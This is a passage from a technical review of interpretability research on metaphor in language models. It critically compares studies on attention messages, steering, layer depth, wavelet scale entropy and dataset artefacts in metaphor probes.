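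Zeng and colleagues made a milder change, lifting the mask only for the ambiguous word. The word's mask-lifted state was still far from its ordinary state, and the distance grew steadily with depth. They interpret this distance as the gap that later words have to bridge. It could equally mean that the mask-lifted states are unlike anything the model normally processes, and some of the growth may occur because hidden states are longer vectors in later layers. Entering the sentence twice and reading the hidden state at the second "key" would have been a safer way to check whether the model can tell the meanings apart.

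### The messages that later words receive

If later words retrieve a meaning from "key", what they receive from it should depend on the ending. In one attention head, the contribution of an earlier token *s* to a later token *t* is the value vector of *s* multiplied by the attention weight:

C(s → t) = α(t → s) · *V*_s

Zeng and colleagues call this contribution an "informational packet", which can be thought of as a message from one token to another. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the packets from the ambiguous word over all heads and all words of the ending. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the averages for literal and metaphorical endings. The distance was greatest at layers 10 to 22 and declined afterwards. Li and colleagues' best subspace in Gemma 2 9B, at layer 19, falls within this range.

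Zeng and colleagues take the peak as evidence that later words retrieve different information from "key" depending on the context. But their formula mostly rules this out within a single head. The value vector *V*_s depends only on the hidden state of "key", which is the same in both sentences, so the ending can change only the weight. If the value vector is (2, 4), a weight of 0.1 gives the message (0.2, 0.4) and a weight of 0.3 gives (0.6, 1.2), which is three times as long but points in the same direction.

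The content can still vary if the ending changes the mix of heads. Suppose one head carries the physical meaning of "key" with the value vector (1, 0), and another carries the abstract meaning with (0, 1). A literal ending might give them weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and a metaphorical ending weights of 0.1 and 0.4. The average messages are then (0.2, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.2), which point in different directions. This is the most plausible version of the hypothesis, and it makes the testable prediction that certain heads consistently give an ambiguous word more weight when the ending is metaphorical, and others when it is literal. Zeng and colleagues don't report the weights of individual heads, so their results don't show whether this happens.

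The averaging makes the result harder to interpret. Each head has its own coordinates, and a further matrix converts the heads' output into the coordinates of the hidden state. The published formula doesn't include that matrix. If Zeng and colleagues left it out of the calculation too, their averages mix numbers that mean different things in different heads.

The peak also lacks a baseline. Attention weights depend on the wording and length of the ending, so two sets of literal endings would produce different messages too. Even two random samples from the same population have a Wasserstein distance above zero, and it can be considerably above zero when the vectors have many entries. The distance is also larger in layers where the value vectors are longer, whatever the sentences mean. Measuring the distance between two sets of literal endings would control for all three effects.

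Later words may not need to get information about the key directly from "key". In "but it opens new possibilities", the word "it" can receive that information first, and "possibilities" can then get it from "it". The model could also work out the meaning from states at "rusty" or the comma that already contain information about the key. Measuring the messages from "key" does not show whether the direct route matters more than these indirect ones. Zeng and colleagues also planned to compare the hidden states of the later words, where their hypothesis locates the metaphorical reading, but they do not report the result.

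### The model's descriptions of its own vectors

To find out what the messages contain, Zeng and colleagues had the model describe them. They inserted a vector into a second copy of the model, in place of the embedding of a placeholder word in a prompt that introduces an explanation of a concept. They treated the text the model wrote next as a description of the vector.

They used the same method for differences between hidden states. To isolate what is new in state *B* compared with state *A*, they removed the part of *B* that points along *A*:

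difference = *B* − (*B* · *A* / |*A*|²) *A*

For *A* = (2, 0) and *B* = (3, 1), the part along *A* is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1).

For "key", *A* was the mask-lifted state from the literal sentence and *B* the one from the metaphorical sentence. In the first eight layers, the descriptions of the difference were mostly off-topic. From about layer 9 to layer 22, they were about a key as something that unlocks a solution or an insight, and in later layers they became more general. For "anchor", Zeng and colleagues also swapped *A* and *B*, and most of the descriptions were then about a heavy object that holds a ship in place.

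They see this as evidence that the state of an ambiguous word holds both meanings at once. But each of these states, computed with the mask lifted, already contained information from its own ending, so the descriptions show at most that the states differ after the model has processed different endings. The claim is about the ordinary state of "anchor", which the model computes before it processes any ending, and neither of their two tests uses that state.

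In the other test, Zeng and colleagues gave the model both mask-lifted states of "anchor", labelled each of them "anchor", and asked for the difference. With states from layers 1 to 5, the output described the two inputs as the same. With states from layers 6 to 23, it contrasted a physical anchor with a metaphorical one, and with states from later layers, it was mostly a request for the numerical vectors. The replies for layers 6 to 23 are hard to evaluate because a prompt to explain the difference between "anchor" and "anchor" is likely to produce a list of two senses anyway. Zeng and colleagues do not report a control with two identical vectors, and if the model also listed two senses in that case, the test would provide no evidence about the vectors.

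The table summarises the descriptions of five attention heads for "key".

| Layer and head | Subject of the description |
|---|---|
| 9, head 11 | The history of keys and their design |
| 9, head 15 | What the key unlocks, such as a secret or a talent |
| 12, head 9 | Whether the key is literal or metaphorical |
| 19, head 1 | The meaning of life |
| 20, head 9 | Unlocking potential and opportunities |

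Zeng and colleagues call head 9 in layer 12 a "disambiguation router". The description of the head's message is a request for context, followed by a question about whether the key is literal or metaphorical. A chatbot would probably reply similarly to the single word "key", so the description suggests that the message evokes the word without a context, not that the head decides between the word's meanings.

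The formula for the messages also casts doubt on the evidence from head 9 in layer 20. The ending can change only the length of the head's message from "key", so if that message concerns potential and opportunities after the metaphorical ending, it also does after the literal one. At best, the description shows that an abstract sense of "key" was available to later words, not that they retrieved it because the sentence was metaphorical.

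For "anchor", Zeng and colleagues examined all 16 heads in each of three layers, which guards against picking only the heads that fit. They rated six descriptions as relevant or highly relevant to the metaphor at layer 9, four at layer 21 and none at layer 40. They call this a peak in the middle layers, but the count falls from each layer to the next. The ratings are also generous. One "highly relevant" description is about a news anchor, a different sense of the word, and a "relevant" one compares the Earth to a magnet whose gravity keeps people on the ground. In the sentence they used, hope "served as one", so the anchor that the heads attended to was literal. They report no such count for a literal sentence, which might have produced just as many descriptions of stability and support.

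The model will write fluent text about almost any vector, which is a problem for all these results. For example, its description of one head at layer 9 explains the abbreviations "i.e." and "e.g.". The model may also be unable to interpret a vector from a late layer when it replaces an embedding. In that case, the lack of relevant descriptions at layer 40 would reflect the limits of the method more than the content of the layer.

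### Steering the ambiguous word

The steering experiment is meant to provide the causal evidence. Zeng and colleagues took the difference between the literal and metaphorical mask-lifted states of a word, computed as above, and added λ times this difference to the word's ordinary state. They used Gemma2-9B-it and found that steering worked best in layers 11 to 22. A positive λ pushes towards the metaphorical meaning and a negative λ towards the literal one. The model completed openings such as "After much thought, she realized that the key". Without steering, one completion mentioned a coat pocket and another the solution to a puzzle. With λ = −1, the key "was made of tarnished brass and fit the old lock perfectly". With λ = 1, it was "a fundamental change in perspective". The same method produced either a bridge with steel girders or a bridge of understanding between two communities.

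GPT-5 classified the completions as literal, metaphorical or ambiguous for values of λ from −2 to 2. The share of literal completions rose as λ became more negative, and metaphorical ones dominated when λ was positive. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the attention pathways from the ambiguous word to later words are causally responsible for the final interpretation.

The examples show that a vector added at one word can determine which sense the model uses next, but they are weak evidence for the pathways because the openings end with the ambiguous word. The model predicts the next word directly from the steered state of "key", so no later word has to retrieve information from it. If that next word is "to", as in "the key to moving forward", the text already favours the metaphorical sense, and the model only has to stay consistent with it. Later words may well attend to the steered state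 too, but the experiment can't separate their contribution from that of the first generated word.

Under the deferred-processing hypothesis, the state of "key" stays neutral until later words settle the meaning. Steering removes this neutrality at the outset, much as an earlier hint in the text would. It therefore tests how the model continues after a word whose meaning is already settled, but not how the model interprets an ending that settles the meaning late.

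The vector is also open to doubt because it comes from mask-lifted states, which contain information about the particular endings they were computed from. The dataset has only about one pair of sentences for each word, so unless Zeng and colleagues used additional sentences, the vector for "key" reflects a single literal and a single metaphorical ending. It may then push the model towards the topics of those endings as much as towards a literal or metaphorical sense. The paper reports no control with random directions or with a vector computed from two literal endings.

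To test the pathways themselves, a researcher would give the model a complete sentence, leave the state of "key" unchanged, and block the later words' attention to "key" in the named heads. The researcher would then ask the model what the key stands for. If the model failed to give the metaphorical meaning, and blocking other heads in the same layers had little effect, the experiment would show that the named heads contribute to the metaphorical reading. Zeng and colleagues report no interventions on the heads they describe, so their account falls well short of establishing a circuit.

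## Why the studies name different layers

Researchers have placed the difference between metaphorical and literal language at layer 2, layer 11, layers 10 to 22 and layer 52. Their models have between 12 and 80 layers, so these numbers mean little until converted to relative depth. The table gives the relative depths for the main results so far. It also includes *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, by Lawhori Chakrabarti and colleagues, which measures how the updates to a word's hidden state are spread across the layers.

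| Study | Model (layers) | Token read | Quantity | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA (12) | Labelled word | Highest compression | 3–6, once 9 | 0.25–0.50, once 0.75 |
| Mao and colleagues | BERT large (24) | All words | Best metaphor detection | 10 | 0.42 |
| Arici and colleagues | Pythia 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B (24, 24, 32) | Average of all tokens | Highest compression | 15, 11, 17 | 0.63, 0.46, 0.53 |
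| Ghosh and Jiang | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Last token of the prompt | First gap in estimated concreteness | 2 | 0.06 |
| Li and colleagues | Seven models (28–80) | Full stop | Largest effect of patching | 10–52 | 0.31–0.65 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (42) | Ambiguous word, mask lifted | Largest distance between meanings | 11–22 | 0.26–0.52 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (42) | Words of the ending | Largest difference in messages | 10–22 | 0.24–0.52 |
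| Chakrabarti and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | Metaphorical word | Higher scale entropy | 5–11 | 0.16–0.34 |

The layer counts come from the models' published configurations. Zeng and colleagues number the layers of their Gemma model up to 43, which fits Gemma 2 9B if they counted the embedding as a layer. Shifting the numbering by one layer changes the relative depth by 0.01 in an 80-layer model and by 0.08 in BERT base, so small differences in depth between rows are not meaningful.

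### Different labels for the same depth

Part of the disagreement is only about wording. Zeng and colleagues describe layers 11 to 22 of their model as middle-to-late, although these layers span the second quarter of the network and slightly beyond. Aghazadeh and colleagues call almost the same stretch the middle, and Chakrabarti and colleagues call their own overlapping range early-to-mid. Most of the estimates fall roughly between a quarter of the way and halfway through the network. The clearest exceptions are Ghosh and Jiang's result, at 0.06 of the network's depth, and the upper end of Li and colleagues' range.

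Li and colleagues found that range even though they used the same method in all seven models. They chose each layer by patching the hidden state at the full stop.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 32 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 14 | 0.50 |
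| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 52 | 0.65 |

The token and the method are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the models or from noise in choosing the best layer. There is some noise, since Li and colleagues used layer 14 in Mixtral, 29 in Llama 3.1 70B and 54 in Qwen 2.5 72B for their difference-of-means experiments on other sentences. But these shifts of one to three layers are too small to explain the gap between 0.31 and 0.65. Results from a Llama model and a Qwen model can therefore differ considerably even if the researchers did everything the same way.

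The table also lets us test whether relative depth is the right scale for comparing models. The two Llama models support it, since their best layers, 11 of 32 and 28 of 80, are at almost the same relative depth. The two Qwen models don't, because the larger one's best layer is much later in relative as well as absolute terms.

Architecture does not explain the pattern in any obvious way. In GPT-OSS-20B, the single concreteness direction became effective at an earlier layer than in the other models. Ghosh and Jiang attribute this to the model's mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many MLPs and uses a few for each token. But Mixtral also has this design, and its best layer is next to that of Mistral 7B, which has no mixture of experts.

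### Where a difference starts and where it peaks

Ghosh and Jiang report where a difference starts, while Aghazadeh and colleagues report where it is greatest. Both results can come from the same curve. Suppose a probe's compression in a 32-layer model is 1.0 at the embedding, 1.1 at layer 2, 1.9 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 32. The difference starts at a relative depth of 0.06 and peaks at 0.44. Aghazadeh and colleagues' curves have roughly this shape, so their probes also began to detect metaphoricity before the peak.

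The same contrast appears within Ghosh and Jiang's paper. They found a gap from layer 2 onwards with regressors, but their single direction worked well only from the middle layers. For steering they chose layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, 25 in Qwen3-8B, 27 in Gemma 2 9B and 15 in GPT-OSS-20B, all at relative depths of 0.63 to 0.69. A reader of only the second half of the paper would probably count it as support for the later layers. The two halves also use different tools, which may account for part of the contrast.

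The starting point depends on the size of the study as well. For *n* pairs of sentences and an average difference of *d* standard deviations, the expected test statistic is about:

t = d · √n

If the difference at layer 2 is a tenth of a standard deviation, *t* is 0.5 with 25 pairs and 2.2 with 500. The usual threshold is about 1.7, so only the larger study would probably detect it. The smaller study might first detect a difference at layer 8, which would suggest that the model separates the two uses later. A peak doesn't move systematically with sample size, but its location is unreliable if the curve is nearly flat, as it was in the larger Pythia models.

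### The same information at different tokens

A layer number is incomplete without the token where it was measured, as the patching experiment with "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" illustrates. At the embedding, the two prompts differ only in the noun, so replacing that one vector turns the first prompt into the second and has the full effect on the answer. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the state at the final colon alone, so a replacement anywhere else has no effect. In between, the information has to travel from the noun to the colon, and Li and colleagues found that much of it passes through the last word of the sentence and the full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full stop matters most at layer 11. The corresponding layer would be earlier for the noun and later for the colon.

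Information needs at least one attention layer to move from one token to another. If the state of "dry" first reflects the metaphorical reading at layer 7, that information can reach the full stop from "dry" at layer 8 at the earliest. All else being equal, a study that examines activations at the metaphorical word should name an earlier layer than one that examines them at the full stop.

Ghosh and Jiang's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, although they read the last token of a long prompt and still report the earliest layer. They measured a starting point, and the last token can receive information directly from the other words of the sentence before the model interprets the noun.

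The choice of token also makes encoder and decoder-only models hard to compare. In a decoder-only model, the curve for the metaphorical word reflects only how the model uses the words before it, so it is uninformative for sentences in which the words that identify the metaphor come later. Arici and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same sentences, but the curves for BERT, RoBERTa and the larger Pythia models were too flat to show a difference between the two kinds.

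### Readable information and causal effect

Probing and patching can point to different layers even at the same token. Suppose information about metaphoricity reaches the full stop at layer 8, and attention copies it to the colon between layers 11 and 15. A probe at the full stop may succeed from layer 8 to the end, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written. Patching the full stop affects the output from layer 8, but the effect fades between layers 11 and 15 as the original information reaches the colon. The patching effect therefore peaks early, while probe accuracy could peak at any later layer.

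A causal effect at an early layer does not necessarily mean that the layer represents metaphor. Replacing the embedding of "skin" with that of "wit" changes the label, but the embedding of "wit" only identifies a word that the model later uses to work out whether the sentence is metaphorical.

Li and colleagues did not publish separability for every layer, so it is unclear whether a probe at the full stop would also have worked best at layer 11.

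Steering is even less suited to finding where a model represents metaphor. Ghosh and Jiang chose their layers from the range in which the direction already separated the two uses well, and they report results for only one layer per model, so a vector might have worked equally well ten layers earlier.

### What remains of the disagreement

Differences between models can't explain why results from the same model point to different layers. Three of the studies used Gemma 2 9B. Zeng and colleagues measured the largest differences between layers 10 and 22, Li and colleagues selected layer 19, and Ghosh and Jiang steered successfully at layer 27. In Llama 3.1 8B, a gap in estimated concreteness appears at layer 2, patching the full stop works best at layer 11, and the concreteness direction works well at layer 20. These results are compatible because each concerns a different token or quantity,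 which largely resolves the apparent conflict between early and middle layers.

Neither the token nor the method can explain the difference between the Llama and Qwen models, and BERT's late peak on VUA verbs is also unexplained. The most important open question about location is whether the gap at layer 2 and the peaks in the middle layers concern the same information. If the early gap reflects the abstractness of the surrounding words, it isn't the start of the process that peaks later.

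### How updates spread over the layers

The methods above examine one layer at a time, but Chakrabarti and colleagues look at how a word's hidden state changes across the whole network. They compare the same word in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They hypothesise that a metaphor requires the model to coordinate its updates more broadly, combining abrupt changes between neighbouring layers with gradual changes over many layers.

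They start by reducing each hidden state to one number. For every pair of sentences, they subtract the literal updates from the metaphorical ones, and they add up the results over all pairs *k* and layers ℓ:

D = Σₖ Σ_ℓ (Δ_met,k,ℓ − Δ_lit,k,ℓ)

v* = D / |D|

Here Δ is the update that a layer adds to the word's hidden state, and *v*\* is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1. The projection of a hidden state *x* onto this direction is *v*\* · *x*. If *v*\* is (0.6, 0.8) and the states after successive layers are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), the projected path is 0.6, 1.4 and 2.6, and the projected updates are 0.8 and 1.2.

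A word's updates over all layers add up to its final state minus its embedding. The embedding is nearly the same in both sentences of a controlled pair, so the direction *v*\* is almost exactly the difference of means at the last layer. This makes it a questionable basis for studying metaphor, because the model uses the last layer to predict the next word. It predicts different words after "The news crushed" than after "The weight crushed", and *v*\* may reflect that difference as much as metaphoricity.

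The next step uses wavelets, which are short waves that fade out on both sides. Chakrabarti and colleagues centre a wavelet on a layer, stretch it to a certain width, multiply it by the projected path and add up the products. The total is large if the path changes over about that width near the layer, so narrower wavelets pick up more abrupt changes. The widths are called scales, and they use 25 of them for a model with 24 layers.

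For each layer this gives one number *z* per scale. The researchers square these numbers, divide each square by their sum to get its share *p*, and compute the entropy of the shares:

pⱼ = zⱼ² / (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_S²)

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

This is the conditional scale entropy, which is high when many scales contribute and low when a few dominate. Suppose there are four scales:

- If *z* is (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 1/4 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value.
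- If *z* is (3, 0, 0, 0), one scale has the whole share and the entropy is 0.
- If *z* is (3, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.75 and three times 0.083, and the entropy is 0.84.

Doubling every update doubles each *z* and quadruples each square, so the shares and the entropy stay the same. But a larger update at just one layer changes the shares and can raise or lower the entropy, so Chakrabarti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a difference in entropy can't come from the size of the update at any individual layer. Reversing the sign of every update also leaves the entropy unchanged, so the measure can't distinguish a word's state moving towards the metaphorical side from one moving away from it.

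### Results in five models

The researchers tested 25 controlled pairs in five decoder-only models. In each model, they found a run of consecutive layers where the metaphorical word had higher entropy. They checked this result with a cluster test, which estimates how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences would produce a run with a combined difference at least as large.

| Model | Layers | Range with higher entropy | Relative depth | p |
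|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2–8 | 0.17–0.67 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 5–13 | 0.21–0.54 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0–12 | 0–0.33 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 5–11 | 0.16–0.34 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 0–13 | 0–0.54 | < 0.001 |

Chakrabarti and colleagues emphasise that all five ranges lie in the early-to-middle part of the network, but together the ranges cover two thirds of the network, so the agreement is loose. The ranges all end between layers 8 and 13, although the models have between 12 and 36 layers. Within the GPT-2 family, the range doesn't move proportionally later in larger models, which it would if relative depth were the right scale.

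The edges of the ranges are also less certain than they appear in the table. A cluster test can show that the two uses differ somewhere, but not at which layer the difference begins or ends. In GPT-2 Medium, 13 of the 25 positions were individually significant, but the range from 5 to 13 contains only nine positions, so at least four significant ones lie outside it.

The wavelets also make the location less precise. At scale 10, a wave's envelope is still at 61% of its peak height ten layers from the centre, and wider waves fade more slowly, so the entropy at layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium depends on updates throughout most of the network. Near the embedding, where the ranges for three of the models lie or begin, much of each wave extends beyond the network. The results are therefore weak evidence against a role for the late layers.

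In GPT-2 Medium, entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1, and the average difference between metaphorical and literal uses is only 0.017, less than 1%. At layer 9, where the evidence was strongest, the metaphorical use had the higher entropy in 18 of the 25 pairs. The difference is too small to classify a single sentence reliably, though it could still be real and informative.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried other measures of the same paths, but only conditional scale entropy gave consistent results. One of the others reversed direction in GPT-2 Medium when the number of pairs grew from 10 to 25. Choosing the most consistent of several measures makes a chance finding more likely. Conditional scale entropy also worked in four further models, which reduces that risk, but only to a limited extent because all the models received the same 25 pairs.

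### A direction fitted to the test sentences

The researchers estimated *v*\* from the same 25 pairs they then used to compare entropies. Even if the labels were arbitrary, the fitting would choose a direction that separates the sentences labeled metaphorical from their partners. The projected paths of the two groups would then differ systematically, and their entropies might too. The sign-flip test keeps the direction fixed, whereas a fair test would shuffle the labels within pairs and estimate the direction again each time.

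A check in GPT-2 Medium partly addresses this problem. A direction estimated from 24 of the 25 pairs put the two sentences of the remaining pair in the right order, whichever pair was left out. This shows that the direction generalises to similar sentences, but not that the entropy difference would hold under the same procedure.

Chakrabarti and colleagues ran a harder test on GPT-2 Medium with the 200 natural pairs from VUA. In each pair, annotators had marked the same word as metaphorical in one sentence and literal in the other. With the direction from the controlled pairs, the metaphorical words had higher entropy at layers 0 to 4. When the researchers estimated a new direction from the VUA pairs, the range moved to layers 5 to 10, within the original range of 5 to 13. They interpret this as two independent datasets converging on the same depth.

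The layer range seems more likely to depend on the choice of direction than on a stable stage of processing. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.964, which is an angle of about 15 degrees, yet switching from one to the other moved the range from layers 0–4 to layers 5–10. The borrowed direction also put only 107 of the 200 pairs in the right order, when guessing would get about 100. Two directions can evidently be very similar without both separating metaphorical from literal uses in new sentences. A few dimensions with unusually large values could produce such a similarity regardless of what the sentences have in common.

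### Effect sizes and controls

The effect size was about 0.17 standard deviations in the natural pairs and about 0.34 in the controlled ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that conventional metaphors need less processing than vivid ones, as the graded salience hypothesis in linguistics would predict. But "crushed her hopes" is also a conventional metaphor. The VUA sentences also differ from their partners in length, topic and grammar, and this variation would reduce the effect size even if the average difference were the same. In some VUA sentences, the words that reveal the metaphor presumably come after the metaphorical word, too late to affect its hidden state.

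The figure of 0.34 is also puzzling. With 25 pairs, it corresponds to a *t* of 1.7 and a one-sided *p* of about 0.05, but the researchers report a *p* of 0.0008 at layer 9, which would require an effect roughly twice as large. They may have calculated 0.34 differently, for example as an average over several layers, in which case it is not directly comparable with 0.17.

Two controls, each with ten items, were meant to show that the difference is specific to metaphor. The first compared literal sentences of different complexity, such as a knife that cuts bread and a surgeon who cuts through layers of tissue. No layer showed a significant difference, and the average within the range was −0.0005. This is encouraging, but a test with ten pairs would detect an effect of 0.34 only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also reused the direction fitted to the metaphor pairs instead of fitting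 one to the literal pairs, and the VUA results show how much that can matter.

For the other control, the researchers wrote sets of three sentences with roughly the same meaning: "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors differed from the literal sentence but not from each other, and the combined difference was significant from layer 4 to layer 16. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that the figurative form matters rather than the content. However, the metaphors end in a noun and the literal sentence in an adjective, so part of speech could produce the whole pattern. A literal sentence such as "She is a fast runner" would have been a better match.

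The study includes no intervention. The researchers propose suppressing particular scales to test whether the model needs the broader coordination. They expect interventions on figurative language to work best in the early-to-middle layers of any model, but the steering results don't clearly support that prediction. In GPT-OSS-20B, Ghosh and Jiang changed the rewrites by steering at a relative depth of 0.63, beyond the range that Chakrabarti and colleagues found in the same model. Comparing several steering layers would test the prediction more directly.

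### Probing and patching every token and layer

An experiment with one model and one dataset could settle much of the dispute. Gemma 2 9B would be a good choice, since three of the studies used it. The dataset could contain sets of three sentences, such as "The wit is dry", "The skin is dry" and "The towel is dry". The noun comes first, so the hidden state at "dry" can reflect it. Comparing the two literal sentences would show how much the hidden states change when the noun changes but the adjective remains literal.

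A sentence of this kind has about five tokens, which gives 210 combinations of token and layer. At each one, the researcher would train a probe and test it on new nouns and adjectives. She would also patch in the hidden state from the metaphorical sentence and, as a control, from the other literal sentence. To test more than the label, she would measure how far each patch shifts the model's preference from a literal paraphrase to a metaphorical one. She could then map where the probe can read the information and where patching changes the preference in the same sentences.

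If the middle layers resolve the metaphor at the word itself, both maps should peak at "dry" around layers 10 to 22, and the literal control should have little effect there. If the model resolves it much earlier, the same pattern should appear by about layer 2. High values on the probing map with low values on the patching map would indicate that the model either doesn't use the information at that point or also holds it elsewhere.

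The researcher would then repeat the experiment with the order reversed, as in "It was a dry wit" and "It was a dry towel". The hidden state of "dry" can't differ between these sentences, so any metaphorical reading must appear at the noun or later. Blocking attention from the later tokens to "dry" would show whether they depend on that state, as Zeng and colleagues propose.

With 200 sets of sentences, each map of patching effects takes 42,000 short runs, or 84,000 including the literal control. That is modest, given that the whole study by Li and colleagues took about 125 hours on one H100 GPU. Running the same experiment on Qwen 2.5 72B would take more computation, but it would show whether that model processes metaphor later than the others.

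## Whether the probes detect metaphor or something that accompanies it

The metaphorical and literal examples in a dataset usually differ in more than metaphoricity. Some words occur mostly in one group, annotators' habits affect the labels, and one group may contain more familiar phrases or different sentence forms. A probe that picks up any of these differences can label most of the examples correctly, and its accuracy across layers then shows where the model represents that difference. The random-model baselines rule out only shortcuts that work without a trained model, so sceptics can raise this objection against every result so far.

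### Labelling a metaphor from half of the sentence

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT to label words as metaphorical or literal, which also adjusted the model's own weights. One version received the whole sentence, such as "The latest developments move us closer to a dark age", another only the word "dark", and a third the sentence with "dark" hidden. The metaphor identification procedure compares a word's basic meaning with its meaning in context, so neither the word nor the context should be enough on its own.

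The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, in per cent. Random guessing scores about 50 or less. None of the test words occurred in the training data.

| Dataset | Whole sentence | Word only | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 84.49 | 78.54 | 71.81 |
| TroFi | 81.24 | 55.75 | 77.28 |
| VUA, verbs only | 73.81 | 62.28 | 67.88 |
| VUA, all word classes | 78.53 | 66.70 | 69.26 |
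| VUA, resampled | 82.00 | 64.50 | 72.42 |
| Noun sentences from psychology | 89.64 | 49.12 | 86.72 |

On LCC, BERT reached 93% of its full score when given only one word, which it had not seen in training. Boisson and colleagues note that the makers of LCC found many of their examples with automatic metaphor extraction tools, which biases the selection. Presumably these tools favoured certain kinds of words, such as words for diseases or weapons, and BERT recognised new words of the same kinds.

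This suggests another explanation for the middle-layer peak on LCC. Aghazadeh and colleagues found that the peak falls within the range of layers where a word's source domain is most readable. If the kind of word largely predicts the label, a probe for metaphoricity should work best in roughly the layers where the kind of word is most readable. The same doubt applies to the transfer between languages. Because XLM-R's representations are shared between languages, a probe that had learned which kinds of words LCC labels as metaphorical could also apply this to Spanish or Russian.

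The results on VUA give the sceptics less support. For the resampled version, Boisson and colleagues took the literal examples, where possible, from words that also occur as metaphors. BERT then scored almost ten points higher with the whole sentence than with either the word or its context alone, so it gained something from combining the two.

*Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on VUA verbs after removing every instance of certain verbs from the training data. The model did best on verbs it had seen but still did well on verbs it hadn't, which is evidence against plain memorisation. For the unseen verbs, the context alone worked as well as the whole sentence, while static vectors for the verbs did not. The model therefore didn't need to compare the verb with its context. It may have relied on something simpler,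 such as an abstract object after the verb.

Both studies used fine-tuning, so they show which shortcuts the datasets offer. They don't show that a probe on frozen hidden states takes them.

### Probes tested on another dataset

A probe that relies on the quirks of one dataset should fail on another. Aghazadeh and colleagues tested this with BERT, using 3,838 training examples from each dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the result for a randomly initialised BERT in brackets.

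| Tested on | Trained on LCC | Trained on TroFi | Trained on VUA, all classes | Trained on VUA verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 84.26 (54.93) | 62.04 (50.05) | 70.35 (50.69) | 70.37 (50.14) |
| TroFi | 59.49 (50.58) | 68.73 (64.96) | 55.38 (49.45) | 59.67 (53.68) |
| VUA, all classes | 62.23 (51.47) | 55.29 (50.47) | 76.86 (56.01) | 71.60 (53.47) |
| VUA verbs | 60.20 (50.88) | 54.55 (51.73) | 72.60 (56.01) | 75.21 (60.03) |

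A probe trained on VUA correctly labels 70% of the LCC examples, 20 points more than with the random model. Different people built the two datasets, using different guidelines and texts, so the probe must have learned something general. A probe trained on TroFi does only 3.8 points better with the trained model than with the random one when tested on TroFi, but 12 points better when tested on LCC, so it must have learned more than which verbs are usually nonliteral.

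Sceptics can cite the 14 points that a probe trained on VUA loses on LCC compared with one trained on LCC itself. The losses are even larger in the other direction. The TroFi probe scores 54.55% on VUA verbs, less than three points above the random model, so Aghazadeh and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the trained model is much better than the random one in every transfer. Probes transfer well between the two versions of VUA, but both versions come from the same corpus.

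The drop may also occur because the datasets define metaphor differently. LCC gives a score of 0 to "suggests" in a sentence where the Second Amendment "suggests a level playing field for all of us". An annotator following VUA's guidelines might mark it as metaphorical, since only people can suggest something in the word's basic sense. If both sets of guidelines gave the same label to 85% of the LCC examples, even a perfect detector of metaphor as VUA defines it would score only 85% on LCC. Relabeling a few hundred LCC examples under VUA's guidelines would show how much of the drop comes from the definitions.

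Another experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues shows how much consistency matters. They trained probes on XLM-R, again with 3,838 examples each, and tested them all on English LCC.

| Training data | Accuracy on English LCC |
|---|---|
| LCC, English | 82.31% |
| LCC, Russian | 78.04% |
| LCC, Spanish | 78.02% |
| LCC, Farsi | 77.30% |
| VUA, all word classes | 68.61% |
| VUA verbs | 67.15% |
| TroFi | 60.54% |

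Probes trained on Farsi examples from LCC scored almost nine points higher than probes trained on English examples from VUA. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to LCC's consistent annotation guidelines, but LCC's four parts also have similar subject matter and perhaps the same bias towards certain kinds of words. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of good annotation from that of probes using these similarities as a shortcut.

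A probe trained on one metaphor dataset may score above chance on another because it detects metaphor, or because it detects something that accompanies metaphor in both datasets, such as the abstractness of the surrounding words.

### Evidence from the models' answers

Two further studies support the sceptics with evidence from what models write. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models. Despite the word "probing" in its title, it does not examine the models' hidden states. The same study appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

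Ye and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the probing studies. They asked models to detect metaphors in sentences from MUNCH, a dataset based on VUA, and in altered versions of those sentences. In one version, they replaced the metaphorical word with a near-synonym of the wrong part of speech, so that "The council appealed by case stated" became "The council complainant by case stated". In another, they shuffled all the words. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

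| Model | Original | Wrong part of speech | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.31 | 23.59 | 22.71 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 30.37 | 33.59 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4 | 34.73 | 43.74 | 12.93 |
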